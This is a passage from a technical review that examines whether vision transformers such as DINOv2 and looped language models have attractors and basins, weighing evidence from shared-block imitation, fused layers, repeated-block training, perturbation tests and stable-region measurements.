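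Jacobs and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training, at skipping probabilities from 0 to 0.9. They excluded the networks trained at 0.7 or higher because their training behaved abnormally. Among the rest, higher skipping probabilities made the vectors at different layers more similar, and a three-block Raptor reproduced those vectors better. Higher probabilities also raised the accuracy of both the original networks and their Raptor imitations.

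There are two possible reasons. First, a layer that may receive input from any of several earlier layers has to compute something useful for all of them, which favours repetition. Second, a network that can lose any layer cannot depend much on a single update, which favours small updates. These keep the vectors similar and easier to imitate, even if no two layers compute the same function. The experiment varied both factors together, so it cannot separate their effects.

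A harder problem for the hypothesis is that Raptor reproduced the vectors of an untrained vision transformer better than those of a trained one. An untrained network's layers have independent random weights, so shared blocks can evidently imitate a network whose layers have not learned to repeat one another, perhaps because random layers change the vectors in a simple way. Skip connections carry the old vector past each step so that the network can add the update to it. Removing them reduced the fit only slightly, so the additive update is not the whole explanation. Random layers without skip connections may erase most differences between images, and a nearly constant output would also be easy to imitate.

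Jacobs and colleagues conclude that block recurrence comes partly from the architecture and partly from learning. They let one network overfit, so that it memorised its training images and did worse on new ones. Raptor's fit stayed high until overfitting began, then its fit to the class token fell. So training affects how well shared blocks can imitate a network, but a good fit alone is weak evidence that the network learned to repeat a computation.

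### Similar vectors without repetition

Tomar and colleagues object that recurrence is too specific an explanation for the squares in the cosine matrix. If each layer in a run changes the representation only slightly, the vectors will stay similar even when the layers compute different things.

A matrix of cosine similarities between layers can show two clear phases even when no two updates share a direction. For example, suppose a vector of length 10 receives five updates of lengths 1, 1, 10, 1 and 1, each perpendicular to the starting vector and to all earlier updates. Counting the starting vector, this gives six successive vectors. The cosines are at least 0.99 within the first three and within the last three, but about 0.7 between the two groups.

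Skip connections make similarity between layers likely, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found that when vision transformers were trained without the skip connections of one layer, the layers before and after it had very little similarity. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2024) reports high cosine similarity between adjacent layers for most inputs, and examines the role of skip connections in preventing layers from rotating or reflecting the whole vector space. Much of the similarity between layers can come from the vector each layer passes on rather than from what it adds.

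*TOAST* (Cannistraci, Antonelli and colleagues, 2024) uses the same similarity without recurrence. It replaces runs of layers with a single matrix, fitted to 500 training images, and leaves the other layers unchanged. In DeiT-S, a small vision transformer trained with labels, replacing the last of 12 layers lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.85 to 73.78 per cent, while deleting that layer lowered it by 0.24 points. Replacing the last two layers with one matrix lowered accuracy to 70.01 per cent. The matrix is applied to each token separately and cannot move information between tokens, so the last layer of DeiT-S does little that requires attention and does not appear to repeat an earlier computation.

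In DINOv2, by contrast, Cannistraci and colleagues found that the late layers were the hardest to replace and the early and middle layers the easiest. Replacing the last layer of DINOv2-Small with a matrix lowered its ImageNet score by 17 points. If the class token had stopped changing before that layer, even the identity matrix would have done little harm. However similar the late layers are, a linear map cannot reproduce everything they compute.

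Tomar and colleagues replaced each run of similar layers with one fused layer, which has the architecture of an ordinary layer, including attention, but is applied only once. They initialised it with either one of the run's layers or an average of their weights, whichever came closest to the run's final output. They then trained the fused layers to match the original network's vectors at the end of each run and at the final output. The table compares the ImageNet accuracy of the fused networks with that of Raptor, using the same number of distinct layers.

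| Original network | 12 separate layers | Raptor, 6 | Fused, 6 | Raptor, 5 | Fused, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT III | 83.1 | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.2 | 82.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.6 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 82.4 |
| DINOv3 | 85.2 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 83.7 | 83.4 |

With six layers, the two methods are almost equal, although the fused networks need half the computation. With five layers, Raptor is one point ahead on DINOv2 but 0.1 to 0.3 points ahead on the other two. Repetition therefore helps little when the network keeps many distinct layers, and may help more as their number falls.

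The comparison is weaker evidence about longer repetition. Six shared blocks spread over 12 layers run only twice each on average, while the first block of the two- and three-block Raptors runs seven times. Tomar and colleagues went down to three layers with Hibou-B, a network for microscope images of tissue. On one prostate-grading task, where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference grades, the original scored 93.7, three shared blocks 93.6 and three fused layers 93.3. In that network, repetition adds little even over long runs of layers, but ImageNet classification with DINOv2 may be more demanding.

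The original layers may repeat one computation even if a single fused layer reaches the same end point. System A in the toy example repeats one map, which moves a point halfway towards (4, 0) at each step. Three steps move the point seven eighths of the way, and a single larger step could do the same. A fused layer therefore shows that the result can be reached without the intermediate steps, but not how the original layers produce it.

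### One block for the whole network

If a few shared blocks can imitate a trained network, one might be enough for a network trained from scratch. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, May 2026) tested this by applying one block 12 or 24 times. At Base width (768 coordinates per token), the single block scored 77.9 per cent on ImageNet with a tenth of the parameters of 12 separate layers, which scored 78.9. At Large width (1,024 coordinates), the single block scored 80.5 per cent and separate layers 80.8. At Small width (384), however, the single block scored only 68.1 per cent, against 78.2 for separate layers.

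Wider vectors helped the small model, whereas increasing the number of steps from 12 to 18 or the number of attention heads from 6 to 48 hardly did. Using more distinct blocks also helped. With 12 block applications in total, accuracy rose from 68.1 per cent with one distinct block to 72.9 with two, 76.4 with four and 78.1 with six.

Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *One Block, Multiple Depths*, found a much larger cost in October 2026. They used the training recipe of DeiT III and compared four designs, including reViT, their own modification of the single block:

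| Size | Separate layers | One plain block | reViT | Four shared blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 79.9 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 78.0 |
| Base | 82.8 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Large | 84.1 | 78.3 | 83.8 | 83.7 |

At Base width, their plain block scores 6.4 points below separate layers, whereas Byra and colleagues found a gap of 1.0. The gap is wider mostly because separate layers score 3.9 points higher under the DeiT III recipe; the plain block also scores 1.5 points lower. Byra and colleagues left out stochastic depth and strong dropout, which might have helped the larger model with separate layers. Their finding that one block nearly matches separate layers may therefore hold only for networks trained below their potential.

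reViT repeats the attention step unchanged but varies the feed-forward step with depth. It stores several feed-forward networks, four in the table, and averages their weights in proportions that depend on the layer number. If θ_e stands for the weights of network e, the weights at step t are

θ(t) = g_1(s) θ_1 + g_2(s) θ_2 + g_3(s) θ_3 + g_4(s) θ_4, with s = t/(L − 1)

The proportions g_1 to g_4 add up to 1 and are the same for every image and token. Each step still runs one feed-forward network, so the computation barely increases. At Small width, the change raised accuracy from 70.6 to 78.2 per cent, so most of the loss came from using the same feed-forward weights at every depth.

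Marking the step alone is probably not enough. Byra and colleagues added a learned vector for each step to the tokens and gained only 0.1 points, although their model had little performance left to recover. But if the feed-forward weights vary, the network no longer applies the same map at every step, which is what would give it attractors in the strict sense.

Bulat and colleagues also trained their models to reproduce the final output of DINOv2-Base, without using its intermediate layers. One plain block reached 79.4 per cent on ImageNet, or 94 per cent of the original accuracy, but its successive states resembled later and later DINOv2 layers only up to layer 7, as measured by the patch tokens averaged over each image. When the model had eight feed-forward networks to mix, its states progressed almost evenly through all 12 layers, and its accuracy rose to 83.9 per cent. Models can therefore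 reach similar accuracy through different sequences of intermediate states, which is why Raptor's training on intermediate layers matters.

The learned proportions give some independent support to the idea of phases. One feed-forward network had the largest share for several consecutive steps, then another did, although no training target specified such intervals. With four networks, assigning the proportions to the wrong networks reduced the similarity to DINOv2's final output from 0.79 to 0.21 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. But the proportions come from a small network whose only input is depth, and a smooth function of depth tends to produce unbroken intervals anyway.

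Even the plain block, which repeats one map, had a banded similarity matrix, with neighbouring steps the most alike and similarity fading with distance. Networks with separate layers show the same broad pattern, so it cannot be used to distinguish the two.

The same weights can have different effects at different steps, because the state they act on changes. In the model of Byra and colleagues, attention located objects best around the middle steps, whereas classification accuracy rose sharply only after about six steps and kept improving. They also removed 60 per cent of the components of the matrix that computes what tokens pass to one another in attention. Accuracy was about 54 per cent when they chose the components separately for each step, but only 23 per cent when they removed the same ones throughout. A difference in the roles of layers is therefore not evidence against a repeated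 map.

A repeated map may also have no useful fixed point. In *Training Crossroads for Recurrent Vision Transformers*, Gruszczynski, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026) trained a single block, applied 12 times in a row, on CIFAR-100 and then tested it with more steps. Accuracy fell from 65.8 per cent after 12 steps to 2.9 per cent after 60 and 1.7 per cent after 108, where guessing would give 1 per cent. The block had learned a computation that gives the right answer at a particular step. If its states had settled by step 12 at a point the classifier could use, the extra steps would not have reduced accuracy.

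Gruszczynski and colleagues made the block more stable by training it to classify correctly at several points during the run. With eight such points, 12 steps apart, it scored 63.5 per cent after 96 steps and 61.3 per cent after 192. Stability over long runs therefore depended on the training objective, and improving it reduced accuracy somewhat. DINOv2's training objective applies to its final output and does not require a state that further layers would leave unchanged.

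### From the imitation to the original

Raptor shows that a few sets of weights, with some adjustment for depth, can compute roughly what DINOv2-Base computes on natural images. They reproduce its output and, more loosely, its intermediate representations, but the model's separate layers could produce these in another way. Training a network from scratch with four shared blocks does not resolve this either. It shows that separate weights are unnecessary, but a network that has them may still use the differences between them.

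The gap is widest for attractors, because an attractor depends on states that the network does not normally visit. In the toy example, systems A and B follow the same path from (0, 0), but a disturbed point reaches the same endpoint only in A.

Training on many images reduces this problem because each image provides a different starting point. An imitation that erased differences DINOv2 preserves would fail on some images. But images vary in only some of the roughly 200,000 coordinates of the state in DINOv2-Base, and a disturbance can point in any direction. Raptor's training does not constrain how the shared blocks respond to a disturbance that no image resembles.

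A closer comparison would use the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in a layer's input changes its output. If the layers of a phase applied nearly the same map, their Jacobians at the same state would be nearly equal, and a faithful shared block would have a similar Jacobian. Jacobs and colleagues matched only outputs. Raptor makes it reasonable to look for attractors phase by phase, but showing that DINOv2 has them would require measuring DINOv2's own layers.

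## What an attractor or a basin would have to be

An attractor is a state or set of states that all nearby starting points approach when a map is applied repeatedly, and its basin is the set of all starting points that approach it. Jacobs and colleagues use both terms for DINOv2. But DINOv2 has a fixed number of layers, each with its own weights, so the terms can apply to it only in a weaker sense.

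### The definition for a repeated map

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, define an attractor for language models that apply the same layers repeatedly. Let Φ be the repeated map, so that x(t+1) = Φ(x(t)). A set A is an attractor if it has a neighbourhood U such that, for every starting state in U,

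distance from x(t) to A → 0 as t → ∞

This condition alone is too weak, because the set of all possible states satisfies it. Definitions usually also require that Φ maps A onto itself and that no smaller part of A meets the same conditions. A fixed point is an attractor only if nearby states move towards it. An attractor can also be a cycle that the state repeats forever.

The map Φ(x) = 1.5x − 0.5x³, which acts on a single number, has fixed points at −1, 0 and 1. The outer two are attractors. The point 0 repels nearby points and lies on the boundary between the two basins. Starting points just above 0 converge to 1, and those just below it converge to −1.

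| Step | From −0.1 | From 0.1 | From 0.2 | Gap between the paths from 0.1 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| 4 | −0.47 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 6 | −0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 8 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The points 0.1 and 0.2 are in the same basin, but they move apart for the first four steps. If a network stopped after four such steps, its states would appear to spread, even though further steps would bring them together.

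### Applying the definition to a network that stops

The definition requires a map that can be iterated, a limit, and a neighbourhood of states that approach that limit. DINOv2 Giant has 40 maps, one per layer, and each runs once. Counting the layer number as part of the state combines them into a single map, which takes (x, ℓ) to (x + f_ℓ(x), ℓ + 1). But this map has no fixed point or cycle, since ℓ increases at every step. Running the last layer repeatedly would give a map to iterate, but that layer was not trained to take its own output as input. Even the single block that Gruszczynski and colleagues trained to run repeatedly lost nearly all its accuracy when they ran it for longer.

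The target could also change from layer to layer, as a sequence of sets in which the next layer maps each set into the one after it. Any trajectory through a finite network is such a sequence, so this definition excludes nothing unless it also requires nearby states to move closer to the sequence.

A limit needs infinitely many steps, so researchers use a tolerance instead. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, divide the length of each step by the length of the vector before that step. They treat a token as converged once this ratio stays below 2 per cent for the rest of the run. But a vector that lengthens by 1.9 per cent at every step passes this test, even though its length doubles in 37 steps.

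How close a small step puts the state to its limit depends on how strongly the map contracts. If Φ multiplies the distance between any two states by at most κ, and κ is below 1, then the distance to the fixed point x* satisfies

|x(t) − x*| ≤ κ/(1 − κ) · |x(t) − x(t−1)|

With a contraction factor of κ = 0.5, a step of 2 per cent means the state is within 2 per cent of its limit. With κ = 0.95, it may still be up to 38 per cent away. Without contraction, the size of the step puts no bound on the distance to a limit.

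DINOv2's class token starts from the same vector for every image, and one starting point cannot lie in two basins, so class-dependent basins cannot be regions in the space of class tokens alone. One solution is to include all the tokens in the state, so that each image is a different starting point of one system. The other is to keep the class token alone as the state and treat the patches as an outside influence. Each image then has its own map, and its basins describe where its class token would end up if it had started elsewhere.

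### Contraction over the layers that exist

A finite network can still bring states together. Let F stand for all the layers from ℓ to the last. F contracts a region U of states at layer ℓ if there is a κ below 1 such that, for any two states x and x′ in U,

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ κ |x − x′|

If each layer multiplies distances by at most a known factor, κ is at most the product of these factors. Ten layers with a factor of 0.9 leave at most 35 per cent of the original distance, and 40 layers leave at most 1.5 per cent. Some layers may increase distances as long as the product stays below 1.

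In this weaker sense, an attractor is a small region of final states into which the remaining layers contract a larger region of earlier states, called its basin. The definition requires contraction because any set of final states has a set of earlier states that lead to it. If leading to the same set were enough to make a basin, every network would have basins, and the images that a classifier labels "dog" would form one.

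Angles need extra care because they can shrink while distances do not. Two vectors of length 10 whose tips are 1 apart have an angle of about 6 degrees between them. If both receive the same update and double in length, the angle falls to about 3 degrees, but the tips are still 1 apart because the update did not depend on the difference between the two states.

Contraction can produce a true limit even if the map changes from step to step, as Huang and colleagues prove for looped language models. A token's update depends on the tokens before it, which may still be moving. Suppose their influence converges, a small change in it changes the update only slightly, and the token's own update always contracts by at least a fixed factor. Then the token approaches the same fixed point it would if the earlier tokens had been in their final states from the start. A similar argument would apply to DINOv2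 only if its successive layers approached a common map.

### Compact end regions in DINOv2

Jacobs and colleagues followed images from five ImageNet classes through DINOv2 Giant. Their appendix gives 1,000 validation images per class, and the main text seems to mean 1,000 in total, but neither figure fits the standard validation set, which has only 50 images per class. They scaled the token vectors to unit length and projected the paths onto principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. The paths curled into compact end regions that differed by class. Jacobs and colleagues interpret these regions as angular attractors, meaning that repeatedly applying a phase's map steers the tokens towards them, apart from some variation within each class.

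This interpretation requires the directions to settle. The flat top of the γ curves supports that, but the support is weakest for the class token, whose direction changes faster in the last layers.

It also requires the paths of one class to end close together, and a projection can exaggerate how close they are. With five classes, the differences between the class averages span at most four dimensions, and principal components tend to capture these. Variation within a class can extend over all 1,536 dimensions. If it were equally large in each, a two-dimensional plot would show only 2/1,536 of the variance within a class, so the regions would look about 28 times narrower than they are. Jacobs and colleagues also describe the plotted paths as those of individual images in one place and as averages in another. Averages would look compact even if the individual images were widely scattered.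 Measuring distances within and between classes in the full space would address both problems.

The interpretation also assumes that the last layers apply nearly the same map. The evidence for this comes from DINOv2-Base, where the last phase has five layers if the depth is divided into two phases and two layers if it is divided into three. If each layer reduced differences by a fifth, 33 per cent of a difference would remain after five layers and 64 per cent after two. Contraction would have to be strong to produce compact regions in so few steps.

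Finally, states near a path must move towards the region where the path ends. The plot contains only undisturbed paths, so it does not show whether this happens. Jacobs and colleagues tested it separately by perturbing the tokens.

### Separating classes without attraction

A simpler explanation is that training separates the classes by the last layer. In a supervised classifier, the training error falls as the final vectors of each class line up with the weights for that class. DINOv2 learned without labels, but matching different crops of one image probably brings pictures of the same kind of object together. A linear probe can classify most ImageNet images from DINOv2's output, so the final vectors must differ by class. Each path ends at its final vector, so the ends of the plotted paths will also differ by class, however the network produced those vectors.

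The two explanations differ in the same way as systems A and B in the toy example. Suppose a network's early layers identify the class and its late layers move the token to a centre for that class. The late layers could work like system B, adding steps that depend only on the class, or like system A, moving the token half of the remaining distance to the centre at each layer. Both would produce compact, class-dependent end regions, but only layers that work like system A would have attractors. The plot of undisturbed paths cannot show which system DINOv2 resembles.

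### Controls that could tell the two apart

Repeating the plot with untrained weights would show how much of the compactness comes from the architecture. In a related control, *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) applied stacks of 12 randomly initialised layers repeatedly and compared each state with a much later one. The cosine with the later state was high in stacks that normalised the input to each step, as DINOv2 does, and received the input text only at the start. Blayney and colleagues call this an illusion of convergence, because the vectors kept growing without limit, which diluted the effect of each new update on their direction. Settled directions can therefore appear without training, although an untrained network would probably not sort its end regions by class.

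Shuffling the layers within the last phase would test whether they apply the same map. If they do, their order should make no difference. Jacobs and colleagues ran a similar test when they replaced layers of DINOv2-Base with others from the same phase, but they measured accuracy, not the end regions. Even if the order made no difference, that would not establish attraction. Layers that add fixed steps for each class would also pass the test, because the sum of the steps doesn't depend on their order.

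Starting points from another class would be more informative. For example, researchers could take the class token of a cat image after layer 30 and insert it into the run for a dog image, keeping the dog's patches. If the patches determine an attractor for the class token, it should end near the dog image's usual final vector. If the class token keeps the information from the cat image, it should end near the final vectors of cat images or somewhere between those and the dog image's.

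Another test is to blend the complete states of the two images, including all their tokens, in varying proportions. If there are two basins, the final vector should stay close to one end region until the blend crosses a boundary, and then switch to the other. In the cubic map, for example, starting points of 0.1 and −0.1 end at 1 and −1. A final vector that moves steadily with the blend would count against attraction. The test should use the vectors themselves, because a classifier's answer has to switch somewhere even if the vectors change gradually.

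### Running a repeated block for longer

Looped language models apply one block of layers several times before they predict the next token. Because the block is a repeated map, researchers can apply it more times than usual and see where the states go.

In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) trained a 12-layer language model, about the size of GPT-2, with separate loops over layer 4, layers 5 and 6, and layer 7. The steps within each loop became much shorter over the first 5 to 10 repetitions, and moves from one loop to the next were much larger than these steps. This resembles the picture of DINOv2 as a series of phases, except that DINOv2-Base's phases may be too short for a similar slowdown.

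Pappone and colleagues also found that successive updates had a cosine of about 0.5 to 0.65 late in training. These are angles of 60 to 49 degrees, so each update still largely continues the previous one, although they describe the updates as increasingly orthogonal. If the steps keep shrinking by a constant factor, the path spirals into a point. If they level off at a small length, which Pappone and colleagues say can happen, the path need not settle. Equal steps that turn by 60 degrees in one plane trace a hexagon and return to the start after six steps. If each turn is into a new dimension, the state can drift away. Step lengths and angles alone therefore do not identify a fixed point.

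Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, plotted the whole path of selected tokens' states in Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that repeats a block of four layers. They ran it for 128 loops, about four times its average in training. Many tokens converged to a point. Some orbited, such as the "3" in a problem about a three-egg omelette, and a few, which they call sliders, kept drifting in one direction. The model was not explicitly trained to produce any of these patterns.

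Blayney and colleagues checked how common the exceptions are on a test set of school mathematics problems. In Huginn, 0.02 per cent of tokens failed to reach a fixed point, rising to 0.14 per cent with the long introductory prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots. But the criterion was generous: a token qualified if its cosine similarity with the final state was at least 0.95 in 90 per cent of the loops, so an orbit that stayed within 18 degrees of the final state would count as a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the paths and warn that the exact shares depend on them.

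They also show that a token's state can change from layer to layer within a block even at a fixed point of the whole block. If a block of four layers returns the state it received, the state after each layer is the same in every loop, but the four states can differ from one another. When they do, the token's state follows a closed path through the block.

Blayney and colleagues compared four models over 128 loops. Parcae, Huginn and a looped version of Llama settled quickly. The fourth, Ouro 1.4B, kept drifting even after its steps had shrunk to a low level, which shows that a model's steps can become small without a fixed point.

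### Whether the model rereads its input

Ouro receives the prompt once, as its starting state, whereas the three models that settled receive it again at every loop. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight models of both kinds and counted a token as settled if its late steps were less than a quarter as long as its early ones.

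| Model | Prompt supplied | Tokens that settled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | Once | 10–19 |
| Ouro 1.4B, tuned for reasoning | Once | 40–62 |
| Ouro 2.6B | Once | 93–96 |
| LoopUS 1.7B | Once | 98–100 |
| Huginn, Parcae and Rec-OLMo | At every loop | 98–100 |

A model can therefore settle in this loose sense without rereading the prompt. However, LoopUS has a gate that smooths its updates, and shrinking steps do not guarantee a fixed point, as Ouro 1.4B shows.

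A simple linear system shows why rereading the input helps. Suppose each loop changes the state x to ρx + e, where e is the input and ρ is a number. If ρ is 0.25, each loop shrinks the difference between any two states to a quarter, and all states approach e/(1 − ρ). If ρ is 1, differences never shrink and the state grows by e in each loop. Blayney and colleagues built ρ into small versions of Parcae and trained them with at most 16 loops. With ρ at 0.25, the model remained stable up to 128 loops, but with ρ at 1, its states kept growing and its predictions deteriorated beyond the depths used in training.

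DINOv2 is closer to the models that tend to drift. It reads the image once, and its skip connections carry the old vector forward in full, as with ρ = 1. Contraction is still possible, because its updates could cancel differences, but fixed points in Huginn are weak evidence for fixed points in DINOv2.

Rereading also changes what a fixed point can preserve. A model that rereads its prompt can lose its starting state completely, because the prompt remains available. A network that receives its input only once would lose that input if all its states converged to a single point. If they converged to one point per class, the network would keep the class but lose everything that distinguishes images within it. DINOv2's patch tokens retain enough local detail for segmentation, so it is implausible that they converge this completely. Attractors that allow variation within a class would have to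 be extended sets, and the definition would have to describe those sets.

Training, as well as architecture, affects how a looped model behaves when it runs for more loops than it was trained on. Huang and colleagues trained models to run for exactly five loops, then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25 per cent when training had backpropagated through all five loops, but by at most 2 per cent when it had backpropagated through only the last two.

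A state can also be stable without being useful. Yang and colleagues trained small looped models on four-digit addition. When they normalised the state after each update to the residual stream, it stayed bounded but settled into a state that produced poor answers. When they normalised only the input to each step, the states grew and accuracy eventually collapsed.

### Basins mapped from different starting states

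To find the extent of a basin, one has to keep the input fixed and vary the starting state. Geiping and colleagues did this for a few tokens in Huginn, whose starting state is normally random. They found the same fixed points, orbits and drifts from several starting states. Olszowiec and colleagues added noise fifty times as long as the starting state to the models that reread their prompt, and the models were largely unaffected. These models therefore seem to have one very large basin for a given prompt. Different prompts lead to different end states because they change the map, not because they start in different basins.

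Looped models do not need random starting states. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part I* (2026) reports that a model started from its embedded input did better on six of ten benchmarks than one started from random numbers. The comparison did not test whether different starting states lead to the same final state.

In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), Ren and Liu found competing basins in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which solves Sudoku puzzles by repeatedly updating a hidden state while rereading the puzzle. For one puzzle, they started the model from many points on a plane through its state space. Runs that started nearer one fixed point reached the correct solution in one or two steps, while runs that started nearer another reached a wrong answer and stayed there for many steps or until the end. A clear boundary separated the two regions. This is much closer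 to the definition of a basin than the DINOv2 plot, because the puzzle and weights stay the same and only the starting state changes. The plane is still a two-dimensional slice of a much larger space. *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026) reports similar basins in a smaller model on several kinds of puzzle. It also reports that adding random noise during the run helped states escape them.

Even the correct fixed point was not always stable. On puzzles with a single row or cell missing, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model kept the right answer only about 75 per cent of the time. Ren and Liu removed this failure by adding easier puzzles to the training data.

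In some of their runs without added noise, the state lingered near the wrong fixed point for many steps and then jumped to the right one. Under a fixed map, a state in the basin of an attracting point converges to that point, so the wrong point must have slowed the state without ultimately attracting it. Only further steps revealed this, and DINOv2 cannot be run for more steps than it has layers.

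## Recovery from small perturbations

The most direct test for an attractor is to push a token's representation off its path and check whether the remaining layers bring the perturbed and original states closer together. Jacobs and colleagues ran this test on DINOv2 Giant and concluded that its trajectories correct themselves. However, they measured only the angle between the two states, which can shrink without any attraction.

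### The noise test in DINOv2

Jacobs and colleagues let an image pass through the first ℓ layers and then replaced a token's vector x(ℓ) with

x̃(ℓ) = x(ℓ) + εu

Here u is a list of 1,536 independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε sets the size of the disturbance. The researchers then ran the remaining layers as usual and measured the cosine distance d = 1 − cos θ at the last layer, where θ is the angle between the disturbed and undisturbed directions. They divided d by ε to get a sensitivity, and compared the sensitivity to noise added at different layers over 10,000 ImageNet images.

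The vector u has a length of about √1536 ≈ 39, so the noise has a length of about 39ε at every layer, however long the token's vector is. With ε = 0.1, the noise rotates a token vector of length 20 by about 11 degrees and one of length 100 by about 2 degrees.

On average, the disturbed path bent back towards the undisturbed one. Patch tokens damped the noise, and their sensitivity varied roughly exponentially with depth. The class token was more sensitive to noise added late, which Jacobs and colleagues attribute to its gathering information about the whole image near the end.

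The average path is weak evidence by itself, because averaging can cancel the noise. If each of 10,000 images received its own noise vector u, their average would contain only about a hundredth of the noise in a single vector and would stay near the undisturbed path whatever the layers did. The final cosine distances avoid this problem because they compare each disturbed path with its own undisturbed path before averaging.

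The sensitivity d/ε still depends on the noise level ε. For a small angle θ in radians, the cosine distance d = 1 − cos θ is approximately θ²/2. If the final angle is proportional to the noise, so that θ = cε, then d/ε ≈ c²ε/2, which doubles when ε doubles. Dividing d by ε², or reporting θ/ε, would remove this dependence. Layers can still be compared at a fixed ε, but cosine distance exaggerates the differences between them because it scales with the square of the angle. If each layer shrinks the angle by 5 per cent, 20 layers leave 36 per cent of the angle but only 13 per cent of the cosine distance.

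### Dilution, normalisation and active correction

Let e(ℓ) be the error, x̃(ℓ) − x(ℓ). A layer adds one update to the disturbed vector and another to the undisturbed vector, so

e(ℓ+1) = e(ℓ) + δ, where δ = f_ℓ(x̃(ℓ)) − f_ℓ(x(ℓ))

If the two updates are identical, δ is zero and the error does not change, but dilution still shrinks the angle as the vector grows. An error of length 1 at right angles to the vector turns it by 5.7 degrees at length 10 and by 0.57 degrees at length 100, where the cosine distance is about a hundredth of its value at length 10.

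Normalisation is a second possible cause, because it keeps errors that only change the vector's length from affecting later updates. This matters little for Gaussian noise, because only about 1/1,536 of the noise's squared length lies along the vector. Normalisation also makes updates less sensitive to errors when the vector is long, because the same error then changes its direction less. This limits how much an error can alter later updates, but the error stays in the running vector.

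In active correction, δ points against the error e strongly enough to shorten it. Since |e + δ|² = |e|² + 2e·δ + |δ|², this happens when e·δ is below −|δ|²/2. Of the three causes, only active correction brings the vectors themselves closer together, as must happen in a basin of attraction.

An invented example shows how dilution can hide what the layers do. A vector grows by a constant factor per layer, from length 10 to length 100 over 40 layers. Noise of length 1 enters at right angles to the vector after layer 10, 20 or 30.

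| Noise enters after layer | Angle at first | Final angle if each layer shrinks the error by 5% | Final angle if the error stays unchanged | Final angle if each layer enlarges the error by 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.22° | 0.12° | 0.57° | 1.39° |
| 20 | 1.81° | 0.21° | 0.57° | 1.03° |
| 30 | 1.02° | 0.34° | 0.57° | 0.77° |

The final angle is smaller than the first in all nine cases, including those in which every layer moves the two vectors further apart. A path can therefore bend back on the sphere even while errors grow.

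Comparing noise added at different layers is more informative. The final vector has the same length wherever the noise enters, so if dilution were the only effect, the starting layer would not matter. Early noise passes through more layers, so it changes the final direction least if the layers shrink errors and most if they enlarge them.

### Two accounts of the patch tokens

Jacobs and colleagues describe the patch result in two incompatible ways. According to their figure caption, sensitivity falls as the number of remaining layers increases, so early noise matters least, but according to their main text, it falls as noise is injected deeper, so late noise matters least. Contraction at every layer would produce only the pattern in the caption. The commands on their project page, *Raptor*, cover the shared-block results but not this test, so they don't help settle which version is right.

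Both passages contrast the patch tokens with the class token, which becomes more sensitive to late noise. This contrast makes most sense if the patch tokens become less sensitive, as described in the main text.

If so, the patch result is evidence against active correction. It matches the last column of the table, where errors grow in length but more slowly than the vector, so their angles still shrink. Jacobs and colleagues interpret the decay as attenuation on the sphere, which could be true even if dilution causes it. The fixed noise size would also favour this pattern, because the noise is a larger share of a short early vector and so has a greater effect on the normalised input and the updates that follow.

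*Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) tested a different kind of damage, the removal of connections, and also reports that a transformer's score fell faster when the damage was in the early layers. But removing up to 40 per cent of the connections in the layer that encodes position left the activations in all later layers similar to their original state. Removing connections is not the same as disturbing a vector, but the results illustrate that the size of a disturbance can affect whether a network damps or amplifies it.

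Noise added to the class token after layer 20 passes through the last five layers, just as noise added after layer 35 does. Strong amplification in those layers would enlarge both, so it cannot by itself explain why the later noise has a larger effect. The layers in between must have reduced the earlier noise or turned it into directions to which the last layers respond less. The class token therefore gives better evidence of correction than the patch tokens do, even though its direction changes fastest near the end.

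### Plateaus and stable regions in language models

Research on language models has measured how far a vector can move before the output changes. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) disturbed the last token's vector near the start of GPT-2 Small and recorded the change in the predicted probabilities or in a vector near the end of the model. They expected a plateau, a range of small disturbances with almost no effect, around vectors the model had produced itself.

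Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, looked for such ranges between pairs of prompts. One pair began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". They took the last token's vectors after the first layer, A and B, and ran the rest of the network from 50 evenly spaced points on the line between them. If F stands for the remaining layers, the distance from the first prompt's output is

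D(t) = |F(A) − F(A + t(B − A))|, with t running from 0 to 1

Janiak and colleagues divided D(t) by D(1), so every curve ended at 1. For dissimilar prompts in Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, the curve was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. They interpret the flat parts as two stable regions and the jump as the boundary between them. Hundreds or thousands of the gates in the last layer's feed-forward network switched sign along the way, so a stable region is much larger than a region in which every gate keeps its sign.

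A network that carried differences forward unchanged would give a straight line, D(t)/D(1) = t, however much its vectors grew, so dilution cannot produce the jump. Using 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, Janiak and colleagues found that the curves were nearly straight in untrained models and became sharper with training and model size. The untrained models had the same skip connections and normalisation, so the architecture alone does not explain the plateaus. Results were similar in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

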